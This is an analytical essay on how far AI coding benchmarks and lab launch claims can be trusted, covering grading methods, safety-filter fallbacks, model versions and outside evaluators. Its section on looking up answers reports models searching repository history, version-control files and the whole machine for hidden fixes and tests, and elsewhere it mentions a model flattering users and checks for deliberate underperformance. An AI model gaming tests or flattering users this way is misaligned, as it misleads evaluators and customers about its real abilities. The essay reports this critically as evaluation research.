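Cognition designed FrontierCode to measure what hidden tests miss. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Maintainers of those projects wrote the tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. They also wrote the grading criteria, which are meant to measure whether they would merge the change.

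Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse a change that failed them. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. A change that passes them all scores the weighted share of all the criteria it meets, including those for style and readability. A model's overall score therefore can't exceed the share of its changes that pass every blocker. If a model passes every blocker on six tasks out of ten and averages 85% on those six, it scores 51%, although by Cognition's standard a maintainer could merge 60% of its changes.

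The grader combines several methods. Ordinary tests check whether the code works, and automatic rules check whether the change stays within the files and the size that the task needs. A language model reviews the code's quality. Another check runs the new tests written by the model under test on the original, faulty code, where they must fail. In the earlier booking website example, a new test for customers born on 29 February would be worthless if it also passed before the repair. For open-ended tasks, a language model can adjust the hidden tests to the names that the model under test has chosen. With this adjustment, a correct solution that did not call its function `get_annotation` would have passed, although a careless adjustment could also let a wrong solution pass.

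One published task shows how strict the blockers are. The model must add a new function that prints warnings and send every warning in the project through it. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same, but the code would break if someone later changed where the function sends its messages. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the attempt scores zero. In a real review, a comment would probably have been enough to get the problem fixed in a minute. FrontierCode gives models no chance to respond to comments, so its scores are a good test of how much correction a model needs but can understate how useful its work is.

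Version 2.0, released in October, covers 55% more repositories. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average, and Cognition added more requirements that models have to infer. For example, a prompt may report a fault in one place when the same fault also exists elsewhere, and a thorough programmer would fix both. Every model that Cognition compared scored lower on the new version.

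| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 Main | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Cognition's own SWE-2 fell from third place in this table on version 1.1 to fifth on 2.0. Cognition built SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further, and the improvement over Kimi K3 is almost the same on both versions, 5.8 points on 1.1 and 6.2 on 2.0. These scores don't suggest that the company tuned SWE-2 to the older version. It probably fell so far because Kimi K3 does badly on larger and vaguer tasks. Cognition deserves some credit for publishing a result that makes its product look worse.

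Cognition is still in an awkward position because it sells a model that competes on its own benchmark, and outsiders can't inspect the tasks, which it keeps private to prevent contamination. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* carries the label "Not enough info". Cognition is also inconsistent about at least one accuracy claim. Lu and colleagues say in one place that FrontierCode has 81% fewer false positives than SWE-bench Pro, and in another that it makes 81% fewer errors of both kinds than leading benchmarks, which is a stronger claim. An outside audit of a random sample of tasks, under a promise of secrecy, would resolve most of these doubts.

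### The message OpenAI added for Astra

In its message to GPT-6 Astra for FrontierCode 1.1, OpenAI said the goal was "clean, mergeable code." It instructed the model to read the repository's instructions, inspect nearby code, follow established conventions and reuse existing utilities, and to avoid needless test files, unrelated clean-up and complexity.

Much of OpenAI's message to Astra resembles the grading criteria. FrontierCode penalises changes that go beyond the task, and Cognition lists reusing existing code and following a project's conventions among the unstated preferences that a good agent should infer, but OpenAI stated them in the message. The message therefore described what the graders would look for, though it contained no answers. OpenAI mentions no such message for the other models in the row.

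Several reasonable arguments support OpenAI. Codex customers get the same benefit, because Codex sends Astra a similar message. Any developer can add the text for a fraction of a cent. FrontierCode's own prompts already contain the project's guidelines on tests, formatting and style, so every model gets some help of this kind. Anyone who offers code to an unfamiliar project also knows that the maintainers want it clean.

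Even with the message, Astra scored 53.3% on the Main set, slightly below Claude Fable 5 (53.5%) and Claude Opus 5 (53.4%). On the larger Extended set it scored 64.5%, again just behind Fable 5. The message matters more for the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 47.5% on Main. If the message added three points, it accounts for about half of Astra's improvement over Sol, which could have been given the same paragraph of text.

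OpenAI published no score without the message, so nobody outside the company can tell how much it affected the result. Cognition's table for SWE-2 doesn't help, because it repeats the same 53.3%. The score is a fair estimate of how Astra performs in Codex, but it isn't a fair basis for ranking models unless the others get the same message or their own products' instructions. OpenAI could measure the message's effect cheaply by running Astra and Sol with and without it.

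### Code that passes its tests and still needs work

METR's maintainer study compares automatic grading with human review. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. The maintainers decided whether to accept each change or ask for revisions, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. METR counted any change that failed the automatic tests as a failure.

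Reviewers disagree with each other, so METR also had the maintainers review 47 of the original human repairs, which the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68%, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if a model passes the tests on 70 issues out of 100 and the maintainers would accept 31 of its changes, its adjusted score is 31 ÷ 0.68, or 46%, which is 24 points lower than its test score. The average gap in the study was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7.

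Some changes were rejected because they did not solve the problem or broke other code, although they had passed every test. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality, which test scores don't measure. Test scores also rose about ten points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate, but METR considers this weak evidence because the result depends on which models the analysis includes.

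METR warns against reading the study as a limit on what models can do. The models got one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the work and resubmit it. Better instructions, such as OpenAI's message for Astra, might have prevented many of the complaints about style. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which might normally have led them to reject a change. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may well be smaller for current models. FrontierCode is the closest thing to an update.

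Ordinary tests also miss security. Compagna (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, ran Astra on a set of realistic coding tasks with separate tests for whether the code worked and whether it was secure. Astra passed the functional tests 82.1% of the time and the security tests 34.1%, up from 67.6% and 20.1% for Sol. If all the secure solutions also worked, about 42% of Astra's working solutions were secure, compared with 30% of Sol's. Compagna's employer, Endor Labs, sells security software, so it benefits from alarming results, but it also reported the largest improvement it had measured between generations of Codex.

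Labs also present some benchmarks as measures of paid work, but these may largely measure the same thing as academic tests. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined a July 2026 snapshot of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, which covered 421 combinations of model and setting. Four of its twelve benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.1, are meant to represent paid work. Models that did well on one benchmark generally did well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.79 between pairs. The four paid-work benchmarks did not form a separate group. In another test, three underlying abilities predicted scores on these four slightly better than a single general ability did, though this depended on the statistical method. So a high Terminal-Bench score mostly indicated a generally capable model. Zhu compared the scores only with one another, so the study can't show whether any of them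 predict how much useful work gets done.

### Models that look up the answer

Programmers read a repository's history to find out why the code looks as it does, but in a benchmark built from old issues, the history can also contain the solution. The SWE-bench Pro containers that models worked in came with each project's full history, including the original fix. VentureBeat reported that Datacurve had caught Claude Opus exploiting this.

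Benchmark owners can remove a project's history, but models may still look for it. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier models unseen problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to find them. Some searched the project's history for the original fix. Some went on to read the version-control system's storage files directly, or searched the whole computer for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. They did this mostly on the hardest problems.

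Gui argues that models learned to search for answers in training, where passing the tests earned a reward and the answer could sometimes be found. That is plausible, although an experiment on finished models can't show where a habit came from. Searching did not help the models in the hardened environment. On a benchmark that does leak answers, it raises scores most on the hardest tasks, which distinguish the best models. It doesn't help a customer, because no fix exists yet for a newly reported bug.

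Outside developers run into the same problem. *Sol loves to cheat* (jumploops, 2026) describes a programmer building a system in which one agent supervised others, and scoring 94% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 before discovering that GPT-5.6 Sol had started to cheat. A leaderboard doesn't show whether cheating raised a score. To find out, someone has to read the records of what the model did, which a launch table doesn't include. Gui published the models' records, so others can dispute which searches count as cheating.

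*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely than older ones to cheat on complex tasks. If so, the scores understate some gains between model generations, because the older models' scores included more answers they had looked up.

### Do programmers work faster?

The most direct way to measure usefulness is to give some programmers AI and others none, and time them. GitHub tested its Copilot assistant this way in 2022 by having 95 programmers write a small web server. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, and the others took 161. But the task was short, standard and unconnected to any existing code, which suited the tool well.

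In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks that they had brought from projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. According to METR, the best models at the time could complete 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

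The two findings are compatible. The developers already knew their projects, so they needed less help than a newcomer would, and they spent time writing prompts, waiting, and checking or repairing the model's output. The benchmark doesn't measure that time. The trial measured one kind of programmer using early-2025 tools, so it would be a mistake to apply its 19% figure to today's agents. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed is more likely to have persisted, which is a reason for caution about any customer's estimate of time saved.

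METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025. METR estimated that developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI and that new recruits took 4% less, but neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no effect. A bigger problem was that some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. The remaining tasks were therefore probably those on which AI helped least, so the true speed-up was probably larger than estimated. METR decided to redesign the experiment.

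That difficulty will get worse as models improve. An experiment that assigns whole teams or projects to different models would be easier to staff than one that takes AI away. It would also measure how much better a new model is than the one a firm already has, which is what a buyer needs to know at a launch.

### Testimonials, demonstrations and company figures

Benchmarks and trials take time, so labs also offer other evidence on launch day.

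| Evidence | Who selected it | What it is compared with | What it would take to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Street's praise for GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Rounds of review per change with each model |
| OpenAI's demonstration clips | OpenAI | How fast a person would be | The prompts, the failed attempts and the unedited recordings |
| Stripe's migration with Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic, from customers' reports | An estimate for a team working by hand | The size of the change, hours of review and later faults |
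| Claude's share of Anthropic's code | Anthropic | The rest of the company's code | The definition of a contribution, and how much code survives |

Jane Street, a trading firm, says in the Astra post that the model "produces code that requires less iteration to reach production quality". This is more informative than most praise because it concerns the review work that benchmarks leave out and names the model that Astra improved on. The quotation contains no numbers, though the firm could support the claim with some from its own records.

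Other quotations show that customer praise does little to distinguish one lab from another. In July, Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) presented Claude Fable 5 as the first Claude model that Silas Alberti, Cognition's head of research, would trust to run overnight. In September, he praised Astra in OpenAI's launch post. He may well be right both times, since Cognition's product runs on models from several labs and benefits when any of them improves, but neither statement helps a developer choose between Fable and Astra.

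OpenAI says that its demonstration clips of Astra are edited excerpts and that the times it gives are for the complete runs. Viewers can't tell how many runs OpenAI recorded before choosing the ones it showed. A demonstration is most useful when the lab publishes the prompt, because developers can try the same prompt once they have access to the model.

Stripe's one-day migration with Fable 5 is the most impressive of these examples, and the hardest to interpret. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives the size of the whole codebase, 50 million lines, but Fable 5 may have changed only a small part of it. The two months a team would have needed is an estimate, because nobody did the same migration by hand. The one day may also exclude time people spent preparing the task and reviewing the result. Even a third of the saving Stripe reported would be worth far more than the model cost.

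Stripe's migration would still be only one success, and migrations often fail. On OpenAI's internal test of database migrations, a different but related task, Fable 5 scored 50.3% and Astra 63.9%. OpenAI built and ran the test, so it isn't neutral evidence about Anthropic's model. But a firm planning its own migration can reasonably expect results somewhere between these scores and what Stripe reported, and would be safer starting with a part of the system it can easily restore.

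Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. A filing deserves more trust than a launch post because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors. The figure is good evidence that Anthropic's engineers rely on Claude for everyday work. But they are unusually skilled at using Claude and have strong reasons to use it, so other firms may not reach the same share with the same model.

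The figure measures the share of code Claude wrote, which could rise without any increase in useful work. If an engineer who writes 100 lines a day has Claude add 900 lines of tests and documentation, Claude's share becomes 90%, but the engineer delivers the same features as before. Anthropic also reported that engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, but this doesn't show that the company's products improved 45 times as fast. To judge how much Claude helps, an outsider would need to know how many planned features and repairs the company finished, how much of the new code it later rewrote, and how many hours its engineers spent reviewing it.

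## Is the model that was tested the one developers can use?

Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the same trained model, but in June 2026 Anthropic reported 88.0% for Mythos and 84.3% for Fable on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1. Anthropic attributes the gap to its safety filters, which sent some of Fable's tasks to a weaker model. Developers can also get something different from the tested model if the lab never sold that version, if it later changed the model or its filters, or if another company runs the model differently.

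### When a weaker model finishes the task

Fable's classifiers look for requests about developing frontier language models, as well as possible misuse in areas such as hacking and biology. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's apps automatically switch flagged requests to the newest Claude Opus model, but the API blocks them by default and returns a reason. Developers can write their own retry or set the API to pass flagged requests to a fallback model, in which case the reply records the switch.

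Some other Claude interfaces always fall back, and report this only as an event in the session. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, includes the programming agent Claude Code among them. Testers who used Claude Code had to search its logs to find out which model had done the work.

Anthropic reported fallbacks in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions, but most benchmarks triggered them more often. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tested Fable 5 before its release, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions.

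| Benchmark | Share of tasks or attempts affected | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (office work) | 2% | Artificial Analysis |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9% | Artificial Analysis |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 9% | Artificial Analysis |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 20.9% | Anthropic |
| Agents' Last Exam (long professional tasks) | about 35% | *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* |
| ProgramBench (rebuilding a program from its compiled file) | 100% | *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* |

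These rates don't contradict Anthropic's. Most customers' sessions have nothing to do with viruses or hacking, while benchmark designers tend to choose hard questions in science and security. A firm that uses Fable to write invoices will probably see a lower fallback rate than any in the table, and a firm that analyses malware could see fallbacks on almost every task.

On Terminal-Bench, once a request was flagged, Claude Opus 4.8 handled the rest of the attempt. If Fable matched Mythos on the other attempts, its success rate on the affected ones must have been about 18 points lower than Mythos's to produce the overall gap of 3.7 points. Opus 4.8 scores only 5.3 points below Mythos on the whole benchmark, so the filters may have flagged the tasks on which Opus 4.8 and Mythos differ most. Chance may also have added to the gap, since the two scores come from separate runs.

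The two versions have nearly identical scores on tests that rarely trigger the filters. Mythos and Fable scored 95.5% and 95% on SWE-bench Verified, 80.3% and 80% on SWE-bench Pro, and 85.0% each on a test of operating a computer. The Batch concluded that the safeguards had made it impossible to measure Fable's capabilities directly. Given these scores, that conclusion is too strong for ordinary programming, though it is fair for biology and security.

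A refusal can also come partway through a task. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, found in *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* that on several of the company's benchmarks, most refusals came after the model had started its analysis. In a typical case, Fable had already run four commands and generated about 1,900 tokens. LatchBio recommends turning on a fallback to avoid losing this work. Customers still pay for rerouted requests, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* points out.

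### Three ways to score a refusal

A tester can count a flagged task as a failure, accept the fallback model's answer, or exclude the task. Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional and academic work, published enough detail about Fable 5.1 to compare all three methods. Vals AI used Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, 23 of 267 attempts needed a fallback, as did 195 of 262 on SRE Bench, apparently the reverse-engineering test that OpenAI also used for GPT-6 Astra. The first two rows below are Vals AI's scores, and the third is calculated from its counts.

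| Treatment of flagged tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SRE Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 79.0% | 10.7% |
| Accept the fallback's answer | 85.0% | 22.9% |
| Exclude | 86.5% | 41.8% |

The right way to score flagged tasks depends on what the reader wants to know. Counting them as failures shows what developers get from the API with its default settings. Accepting the fallback shows what they get if they turn it on, although part of the score then comes from another model. Excluding the flagged tasks gives the best estimate of Fable's ability on work that its filters allow. But this leaves only 67 tasks on SRE Bench, and they may be easier than the rest. A fair comparison would also need the rival models' scores on the same 67 tasks.

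How a test treats refusals can greatly change a model's rank. With the fallback on, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and ranked second on Vals AI's leaderboard. With refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th, according to The Batch. The fallback model, Opus 4.8, must therefore have correctly answered at least 37% of all the questions. But counting refusals as failures lowered Fable's overall score on the Vals Index, a set of business tasks, by only 0.22 points.

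Agents' Last Exam reported that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 17.6% on the tasks that Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5, and 22.0% on all tasks. These figures don't quite fit the reported refusal rate. If Opus had taken over 35% of the tasks, the combined pass rate would have been 21.0%, while 22.0% implies that it took over about 15%. The evaluators may have counted refusals and completed handovers differently.

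Anthropic published a ProgramBench score of 84–93% for Mythos but none for Fable, because Fable's cyber filters block the benchmark's central task. BestHub's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First* reports that a combined ranking put Fable first through its fallback model. If the ranking is accurate, Fable's first place reflects the performance of that fallback, Opus 4.8, but BestHub is a minor site and the ranking needs better confirmation.

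ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 for a different reason. It requires every company whose models it tests to agree not to retain its private puzzles, and Anthropic keeps all Fable traffic for 30 days. Anthropic had promised not to train on the data, but ARC Prize could not have checked that, and a leak would have ruined puzzles that took it a long time to make. ARC Prize had results for Fable 5.2 by November, so the two presumably reached an agreement.

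### One column for two models

Anthropic's summary table for the June release has separate columns for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but only four of its 26 rows have scores for both. Another 15 have scores only for Mythos, and seven only for Fable. The Mythos-only rows include tests of biology, medicine and advanced academic knowledge, where Fable's filters are most likely to intervene. On HealthBench Professional, for example, the table gives a score of 66.0% for Mythos but none for Fable, the version a hospital could buy.

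R&D World filled several of these gaps with an asterisk to indicate that Fable's score effectively matches Mythos's unless a classifier intervenes. That exception matters on Humanity's Last Exam, where Artificial Analysis found fallbacks on 9% of questions. Mythos led Opus 4.8 by 9.2 points in Anthropic's tests without tools, while Fable with its fallback led Opus 4.8 by a little over 7 points in Artificial Analysis' tests. The filters may therefore have lowered Fable's score by about two points, although the two testers used different procedures.

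In its launch table for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI leaves Fable out of three life-science tests but treats its refusals differently elsewhere. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI accepted Opus 5's answers when Fable 5.1 refused, but it mentions no such fallback for Fable 5. On ScreenSpot-Pro and ExploitGym, the scores in Fable's columns are Mythos's, which OpenAI states in a footnote.

The substitution hardly matters on ScreenSpot-Pro, where the model has to find buttons and menus in screenshots, but it matters a great deal on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can write attacks on software. Fable 5.1 scores 30.4% in the table, but Anthropic designed Fable's filters to block this kind of work. With a fallback, a customer would get something closer to Opus 5's 22.0%, and without one probably almost nothing. The row is a reasonable comparison of underlying ability, because OpenAI also ran Astra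 and GPT-5.6 Sol without their production safeguards, but none of its leading scores describes what an ordinary customer can do.

The filters remained in version 5.2, but the arrangement was easier to see. Anthropic explained it near the top of its November launch post, and invited organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos through programmes it had recently expanded. The fallback now appears in the title of Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Buyers can tell from the title that some of the answers behind the score of 65 may come from another model, but not how many.

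A score measured with a fallback can also change while Fable itself stays the same. Anthropic's apps send flagged requests to the latest Opus model, so every new Opus improves the answers users get under Fable's name. Anthropic can also narrow its filters, as it did for biology after Fable 5 returned from suspension. The fallback rates from June are therefore a poor guide even to Fable 5 as customers use it now.

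### Models that nobody could buy

Labs sometimes publish scores for a version they never release. In December 2024, OpenAI let ARC Prize test an early o3 on ARC-AGI-1, its first set of visual puzzles. Willison (2024) quotes François Chollet's announcement that o3 had scored 75.7%, and 87.5% in a configuration that used 172 times as much computation. The highest earlier score Chollet mentions for an OpenAI model was 5%, for GPT-4o.

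After OpenAI began selling o3 in April 2025, ARC Prize tested it again and measured 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, adapted for chat and product use, and that every version on sale used less computation than the one tested in December. Epoch AI found a similar gap in mathematics. OpenAI had announced a score above 25% on FrontierMath, but Epoch AI measured about 10% for the released model on a slightly different set of problems.

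Forecasters were right to take the December result seriously as evidence of what reasoning models could do. It was misleading for developers, though, because the score came from a more expensive system than any they could use four months later. The two sets of results don't show how much of the drop came from the reduced computation and how much from the changes to the model.

Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 was harder to defend. Meta advertised that its Maverick model ranked second on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. The model it entered was an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation, which wrote long, cheerful replies full of emojis. Meta published the weights of a different version, which ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. Meta had described its entry as "experimental", but LMArena said that Meta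 should have made clearer that it had customised the model to please voters.

Smaller differences of this kind are common. Anthropic tested a near-final version of Opus 4.8 on ProgramBench. It also used an earlier version of Mythos 5, trained to be helpful without refusing harmful requests, to test how far the model could help someone make biological weapons. That is the right choice for a safety test, because refusals would hide what the model can do, but the results are for a version that isn't a product.

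API limits can prevent developers from reproducing a score even when they have the same model that was tested. Anthropic notes that outsiders can't reproduce its no-tools scores on Humanity's Last Exam, because some questions take longer than the one hour the public API allows. The longest GraphWalks tests it ran, in which a model traces connections through a huge network, exceed the API's limit of a million tokens, so customers can't run them. Mythos 5 scored 79.4% on one of these tests.

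### A fixed version or a moving name

A snapshot is a fixed version of a model that developers can request by a specific name, which often includes a date. An alias is a name that the lab can point at a different snapshot later. Until late June 2023, for example, developers who requested `gpt-4` got the March 2023 snapshot. OpenAI then pointed `gpt-4` at a June snapshot. Developers who requested the March snapshot by its full name kept it, while those who requested `gpt-4` got a different model without changing their code.

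Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared those two snapshots in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). GPT-4's accuracy at deciding whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of its programming answers that would run exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%. The June version often wrapped its code in formatting marks, which the researchers' test treated as part of the program, so correct code could fail. Many people still took the results as proof that GPT-4 had become worse. The study is only weak evidence of that, but it is good evidence that a change in how a model formats its answers can break a developer's product even when the answers are still correct.

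GPT-6 Astra has no dated name. On the model page in its documentation, OpenAI explains that snapshots let developers lock in a version "so that performance and behavior remain consistent", and lists a single entry, `gpt-6-astra`. The model behind that name may well be fixed, since OpenAI describes the name as the default snapshot and gave its later models, GPT-6.1 and 6.2, new names. But without a date or a second entry, developers can't tell from the name whether the model they request in December is the one OpenAI tested in September.

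Two models can share one name at the same time. OpenAI states that the GPT-5.6 Sol in its launch table is the version in its API, Codex and ChatGPT Work, and that the version in ChatGPT's normal chat window is slightly different. Someone who tries Sol in that window before building a product on it is therefore testing a slightly different model from the one the product will use.

A snapshot doesn't keep the software around the model constant either. When Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, one of its safeguards responded to requests about building frontier language models by altering Fable's capabilities while it ran. By 11 June, Anthropic had replaced this safeguard with an ordinary fallback, which hands such requests to an Opus model. A tester who ran these tasks on launch day and again three days later would have measured two different systems under the same name. The replacement is much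 better for testers because the API reports when another model takes over.

### Faults and updates after launch

Users often complain that a model has become worse. These complaints are hard to assess, because people notice failures more as the novelty wears off and give a model harder work as they come to trust it. Some complaints are right, however. In September 2025, after weeks of complaints about Claude, including from Claude Code users, Anthropic published an account of three faults in the systems that ran its models.

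The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer prompts. It began in early August and affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic then increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Later requests from the same user tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people got worse responses for days while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in that period had at least one misdirected message.

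The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third came from an error in the compiler, the software that translates Anthropic's code for its chips, and could make a model miss its most likely next token. Anthropic said it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. It also admitted that its evaluations had not caught the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake.

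This account deserves trust because Anthropic published embarrassing details that nobody outside the company could have found. It also shows that a launch score can guarantee little, because the faults appeared even though the trained model had not changed. Developers who had requested a dated snapshot would have had the same faults.

Labs also make deliberate changes that they later regret. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and agree with bad ideas. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later. The update had done well in tests before release and in a trial with a small group of users, although some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. None of OpenAI's benchmarks measured flattery, so high scores did not rule it out.

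Several websites now rerun tests on live models to catch such changes. One, AI Stupid Level's *claude-fable-5 Benchmark & Live Performance Score (2026)* (2026), gives Fable 5 a score of 74 out of 100 and calls its recent trend steady. Such a site could detect a large fault within days. But the score combines several sets of tests, and a small dip could come from chance, a busy service or a retuned filter. A dip is therefore a reason for developers to run their own tests, but it doesn't establish that the model has got worse.

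### The same model on different hosts

When a lab publishes a model's weights, many companies can run it, and they don't all run it the same way. Some store the weights with less precision to save memory, which is called quantisation. Others make mistakes in the prompt format or cut off long answers. In Epoch AI's tests of GLM-4.6, the choice of provider could halve the score.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a way to detect such differences in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They sent the same prompts to a host and to their own copy of the published weights, collected several answers to each, and tested statistically whether both sets could have come from the same model. Of 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed from the original model's by more than chance would explain. Those answers weren't necessarily worse, but Meta's published scores may not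 apply to those services.

This check is harder for closed models because outsiders have no original copy to compare with. Closed models can still differ between hosts. During Anthropic's routing fault in 2025, the share of misdirected Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 16% on Anthropic's own service but at only 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock. A developer testing Claude on Bedrock at the time would have learned little about what customers on Anthropic's service were seeing. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon all offer GPT-6 Astra, and their filters, time limits and default settings may differ.

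### What a developer can check

Developers should request a dated snapshot where the lab offers one, and move to a newer one only after testing it. Astra doesn't have dated snapshots yet, so developers who use it depend more on their own records. The most useful details to record with each request take up little space.

| What to record | What a change could reveal |
|---|---|
| The model named in the reply, and any refusal or fallback | A moved alias or a retuned filter |
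| Effort level and output cap | A new default setting |
| Host and region | A difference between providers |
| Reasoning tokens and time taken | A change in how much the model reasons, or a busy service |
| The developer's own prompt and harness version | A fault on the developer's side |

The last row is easy to forget. Many products change every week, and a new instruction in a prompt can reduce quality as much as anything the lab does.

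When a firm's records show that something has changed, it can use a private test set to find out whether the change matters. The set could be 100 tasks from the firm's past work, each with a reliable way to check the answer. The firm could run them when it adopts a model and every week after that. It should keep the tasks off public websites, where they could end up in training data. If its contracts forbid a lab to store customers' documents, it should remove private details before running the tests.

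Small weekly changes in the score will not show that the model has changed. Suppose the model has an even chance of solving 28 of the 100 tasks and always gives the same result on the others. Two runs of an unchanged model will typically differ by about 3.7 points, so the firm should investigate only a drop of more than about seven points. With five attempts at each task, it could detect a drop of a little over three points. Even then, chance would produce about one false alarm a year, so the firm should first rerun the test after a bad week.

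If the drop persists, the firm can compare the old and new answers task by task. More refusals suggest a change in the filters, and shorter reasoning suggests a change in the effort setting. If neither has changed, the firm can send the same tasks to another host or to an older snapshot. If the results recover there, the firm can move its work while it reports the fault, and can give the lab's engineers an example they can reproduce.

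## Who checks the claims, and what must labs disclose?

A firm can test a model on work the firm has already done, but few firms could find out for themselves whether the model can break into a well-protected network or finish a project that would take a person a week. Most depend on the lab or an outside evaluator for that. The law now requires labs to publish something about a new model's risks, but hardly anything about its benchmark scores.

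### Who the outside evaluators are

The company Artificial Analysis compares models' ability, cost and speed. On its subscription page, it offers single-user subscriptions for $417 a month and custom testing for large customers, and promises that providers "cannot pay for results, methodology changes, or listing". It aims to test leading models within 24 hours of their release. Its score for GPT-6 Astra was already in OpenAI's table on launch day, so it must have had access to the model before its release.

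Artificial Analysis has some ties to the labs it ranks. The backers it names include Adam D'Angelo, who has sat on OpenAI's board, and Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who joined Meta in 2025. In November it helped Google DeepMind launch a benchmark. The company's results show no obvious favouritism, though. Its launch-day score for Astra was lower than its scores for three Claude models.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit funded by grants, donations and commissions, runs many benchmarks itself and owns FrontierMath. OpenAI commissioned the original FrontierMath problems and received most of them, with their solutions. Epoch AI disclosed this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced its first o3 results, and later admitted that it should have been more open. It withholds some problems from OpenAI as a check.

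ARC Prize, the donor-funded nonprofit behind ARC-AGI-3, also tested Astra before launch. OpenAI quotes staff from both nonprofits in its launch post. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calls Astra a "meaningful step change", and Greg Burnham of Epoch AI writes of the "end of one era, start of another". Being quoted in a lab's launch post brings an evaluator publicity that a critical comment would not, though these quotations don't show that either organisation skewed its results.

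METR, another nonprofit, studies how well models work on their own and whether they could escape human control. It relies on donations and does not take payment from labs for its evaluations. OpenAI gave METR unusually deep access to GPT-5 before releasing it in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of the model's reasoning found many cases of cheating and helped show that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. METR disclosed that, in return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the public report. METR has since gained deeper access to the labs. It lists an October 2026 assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, and an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

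Two government bodies test models for dangerous abilities. The British government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give CAISI's predecessor access to models before and after release. Labs take part in this testing voluntarily, and neither body can block a release.

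CAISI also compares American models with foreign ones. In 2025, it reported that DeepSeek's models trailed American models in performance, cost and security. The US government has an interest in that conclusion, so the method matters. Costa describes a more recent CAISI evaluation that used private tasks, gave the models the same harness and token budgets, and applied a statistical method that accounts for each task's difficulty. With that method, two models that solve the same number of tasks can receive different ratings if one solves harder tasks.

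| Evaluator | What it measures | Access before launch | Who pays | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
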